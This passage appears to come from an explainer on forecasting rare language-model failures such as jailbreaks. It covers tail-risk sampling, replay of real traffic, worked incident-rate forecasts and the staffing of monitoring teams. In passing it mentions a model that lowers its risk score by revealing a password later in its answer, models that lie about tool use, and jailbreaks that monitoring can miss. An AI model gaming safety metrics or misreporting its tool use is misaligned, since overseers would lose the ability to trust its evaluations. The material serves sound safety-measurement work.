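Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its risk easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where users try to extract a password from a small model, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. The largest model they trained had 8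 billion parameters.

### Measuring very small probabilities

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities. They create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the unsafe version. An answer that the original would write a thousandth as often as the unsafe version counts as 0.001 of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

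They also found that the wording of a request can matter more than its content. When another AI model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it an attack, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the probability went from about one in 8 million to 28%. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore greatly underestimate the mean failure probability.

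Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This is much easier than forecasting a deployment. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because they split the requests at random, both groups probably contained rewordings of the same original requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use on commercial models without the weights, which splits a rare event into steps. A tester could keep the tenth of the prompts with the most severe results, generate similar prompts, keep the worst tenth again, and so on. Six steps are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million, and each step only requires estimating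 a probability of one in ten. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested for excessively long answers, not jailbreaks. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift computation to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead concentrates sampling on the inputs where models fail most often. On mathematics problems, this showed that failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

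All these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given set of prompts. A forecast of the first incident also depends on how often users will send such prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI got that information from real traffic. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or giving disallowed sexual content. The share of bad answers served as the forecast for the new model. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results from real use.

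OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale across three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5. This is far smaller than the errors of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because most of these behaviours were common enough to appear many times in the sample.

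The correlation also partly reflects lasting differences between categories. Some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently dozens of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast gets their order roughly right. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor. It was more useful when rates changed: it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

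The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The team forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real service. They estimate that without such differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Outsiders can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat, though less accurately. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate.

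The rates also changed after launch, and for a typical category they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, but a forecast that assumes a constant rate would miss it whatever the cause.

Some of the 20 categories are close to jailbreaks. The rate of compliance with requests about violent crime was 15.9 per 100,000 answers, exactly as forecast. If every such answer counts as a jailbreak, the first would come after about 6,300 answers on average. At a billion answers a day, that takes about half a second, which is too soon for a forecast of the date to be useful.

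Ordinary traffic is a poor basis for forecasting the first universal jailbreak. The sample probably missed many determined attackers, because it left out programs that connect to the model directly, business accounts, temporary chats and users who don't share their data. Attackers also adapt to the model's answers, whereas a replayed conversation contains messages written for the old model and stops after one new answer. A more capable model may also attract people who had no reason to attack the previous one.

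Rare failures are also hard to forecast because a test sample may not contain any. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times a day. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to attacks by expert testers.

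### What a twentyfold error does to the date

The errors average a factor of 19, and the worst miss is a factor of 21. The effect of such an error on the predicted date depends on how the fleet grows. The forecast median is 30 days in every row of the table.

| Growth in users | True rate 10 times higher | 20 times higher | 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 1.5 days | 300 days |
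| Steady, starting from zero | 9.5 days | 6.7 days | 95 days |
| Doubling every week | 10.6 days | 6.6 days | 53 days |

If the number of users is constant, the forecast time to the first incident is wrong by the same factor as the estimated incident rate. Growth in the number of users makes the timing error smaller because most of the exposure comes late.

### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose that a fleet serves a billion queries a day and that one in a million is a serious attempt at a jailbreak. If real attackers do as well as those in Claude Fable 5's public bug bounty, with its two task-specific jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, the mean failure probability is

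p̄ = 1/1,000,000 × 1/50,000 = 2 × 10^−11

and the fleet can expect 0.02 jailbreaks a day, or one every 50 days. The median time to the first is ln 2/0.02, or about 35 days.

Even if this rate were exactly right, the date of the first jailbreak would be very uncertain. Under the exponential law, it has a 5% chance of coming within 2.6 days and a 5% chance of taking more than 150. The ratio of these two times is ln 20/ln(20/19), or about 58, whatever the rate.

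The rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only two successes. A gamma distribution with a relative variance of 1/2 is a reasonable way to represent this uncertainty. The public release may also be easier or harder to attack than the bounty version, so the last row of the table also includes the gamma common factor introduced earlier, with variance 1. The expected rate is 0.02 a day in every row.

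| Sources of uncertainty | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 2.6 days | 35 days | 150 days | 58 |
| Chance and two successes | 2.6 days | 41 days | 347 days | 134 |
| All of these and a common factor | 2.7 days | 64 days | 4.7 years | 630 |

The early end of the range barely changes across the three rows because they have the same expected rate, as in the earlier comparison of common factors. Neither the bounty nor the traffic can rule out a very low rate, so the late end changes a lot. A developer can therefore forecast the risk in the first few days more reliably than the typical date, if the expected rate is about right.

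That condition is hard to meet, since the share of serious attempts in this example is an assumption. If it were one in 100,000 queries, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and the 5% mark would come after about six hours. Anthropic confirmed a minor bypass of Fable 5 within three days of its release, which had a chance of about 6% according to the first row. Attackers may have made more or better attempts than the example assumes, or the bypass may have been easier to find than the jailbreaks in the bounty. A single incident isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

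### Learning from the first few incidents

Once incidents start, they quickly become more informative than the forecast. If the rate is constant and the r-th independent incident happens at time t, the natural estimate of the rate is r/t. Its relative error is roughly 1/√r, so halving the error takes four times as many incidents.

| Incidents | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
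| 1 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

After one incident, the rate is uncertain by a factor of more than 100. After five, the factor falls to about 6, which is smaller than the typical error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts of aggregate risk.

A developer can also combine the incidents with the original forecast. If the forecast rate is m with relative variance v, and uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, then after r incidents in t days the updated rate is

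(1/v + r) / (1/(vm) + t)

The forecast therefore carries as much weight as 1/v observed incidents. In the last row of the worked example, the two sources of uncertainty about the rate combine to a relative variance of 2, so the forecast has the weight of about half an incident. If the first jailbreak arrives on day 10, the expected rate rises from one every 50 days to one every 23 days. Five incidents by day 40 would raise it to one every 12 days, and none by day 60 would lower it to one every 170 days.

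These updates are only as accurate as the count. It should exclude copies of a published jailbreak, and it will miss any jailbreak that monitoring fails to detect or that an attacker withholds. The count also needs a measure of exposure. Pan and colleagues, whose incident reports lack one, use the reports only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

Repairs also limit how accurate the forecast can become. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system's reliability expires when the model, its tools or its data change. If a developer improves the safeguards after every jailbreak, the fifth incident comes from a different system than the first, and the error no longer falls as 1/√r. Past incidents still help if the developer can estimate how much each repair lowered the risk, for example by replaying old attacks. But a new attack method could change the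 rate again, so Pan and colleagues recommend continuous statistical testing for such changes.

### Release stages, reviewers and repair teams

The rule of three can help a developer decide how fast to expand a release. If all the stages so far were clean, and the next one has k times their combined exposure, the expected number of failures in it is below 3k with 95% confidence. This limit is 30 expected failures for a stage with ten times the earlier exposure, and three for a stage that matches it. A developer whose team can handle about three incidents per stage could therefore double the total exposure each week, which would take daily traffic from a million queries to a billion in about ten weeks.

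This schedule works only if attackers make up the same share of every stage. If the first users are trusted customers, we learn almost nothing about attackers from their weeks without an incident. Inviting expert testers into the early stages would help, as would measuring exposure in serious attempts rather than total queries.

The forecast also affects how a developer should organise monitoring. Suppose a filter flags one in 10,000 harmless queries for human review. At a billion queries a day, it would flag 100,000 a day, and spending a minute on each would require more than 200 full-time reviewers. In the worked example, they would read about five million harmless messages per jailbreak, even if the filter caught every jailbreak.

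Near misses provide more information for less work. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would show how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour before it occurs. The developer could keep refitting the line as new queries arrive, so changes in what users send would affect this forecast less than one made before launch. A hundred near misses would be enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 10%. To estimate the jailbreak rate from it, the developer would have to assume that the ratio of jailbreaks to near misses stays stable, but a new kind of attack could change that ratio by producing no near misses at all.

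Underestimating the chance of an incident rarely does the same harm as overestimating it, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily. Suppose that an incident with nobody ready to respond costs 20 times as much as keeping a team on call for a week. The team is then worth its cost if the chance of a jailbreak that week is above 5%. In the worked example the chance is 13%, so the developer should have the team ready on launch day, even though the median date for the first jailbreak is more than a month away. If the rate were a tenth as high, the chance would be 1.4% and the team would not be worth its cost, so a tenfold error, which is common in these forecasts, is enough to reverse the decision.

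The team may also have to deal with two incidents at once. If a repair takes a week, the original rate implies a 13% chance that someone independently finds a second jailbreak in that time. But a first jailbreak on day 10 is evidence of a higher rate, which raises the forecast chance to about 24%.
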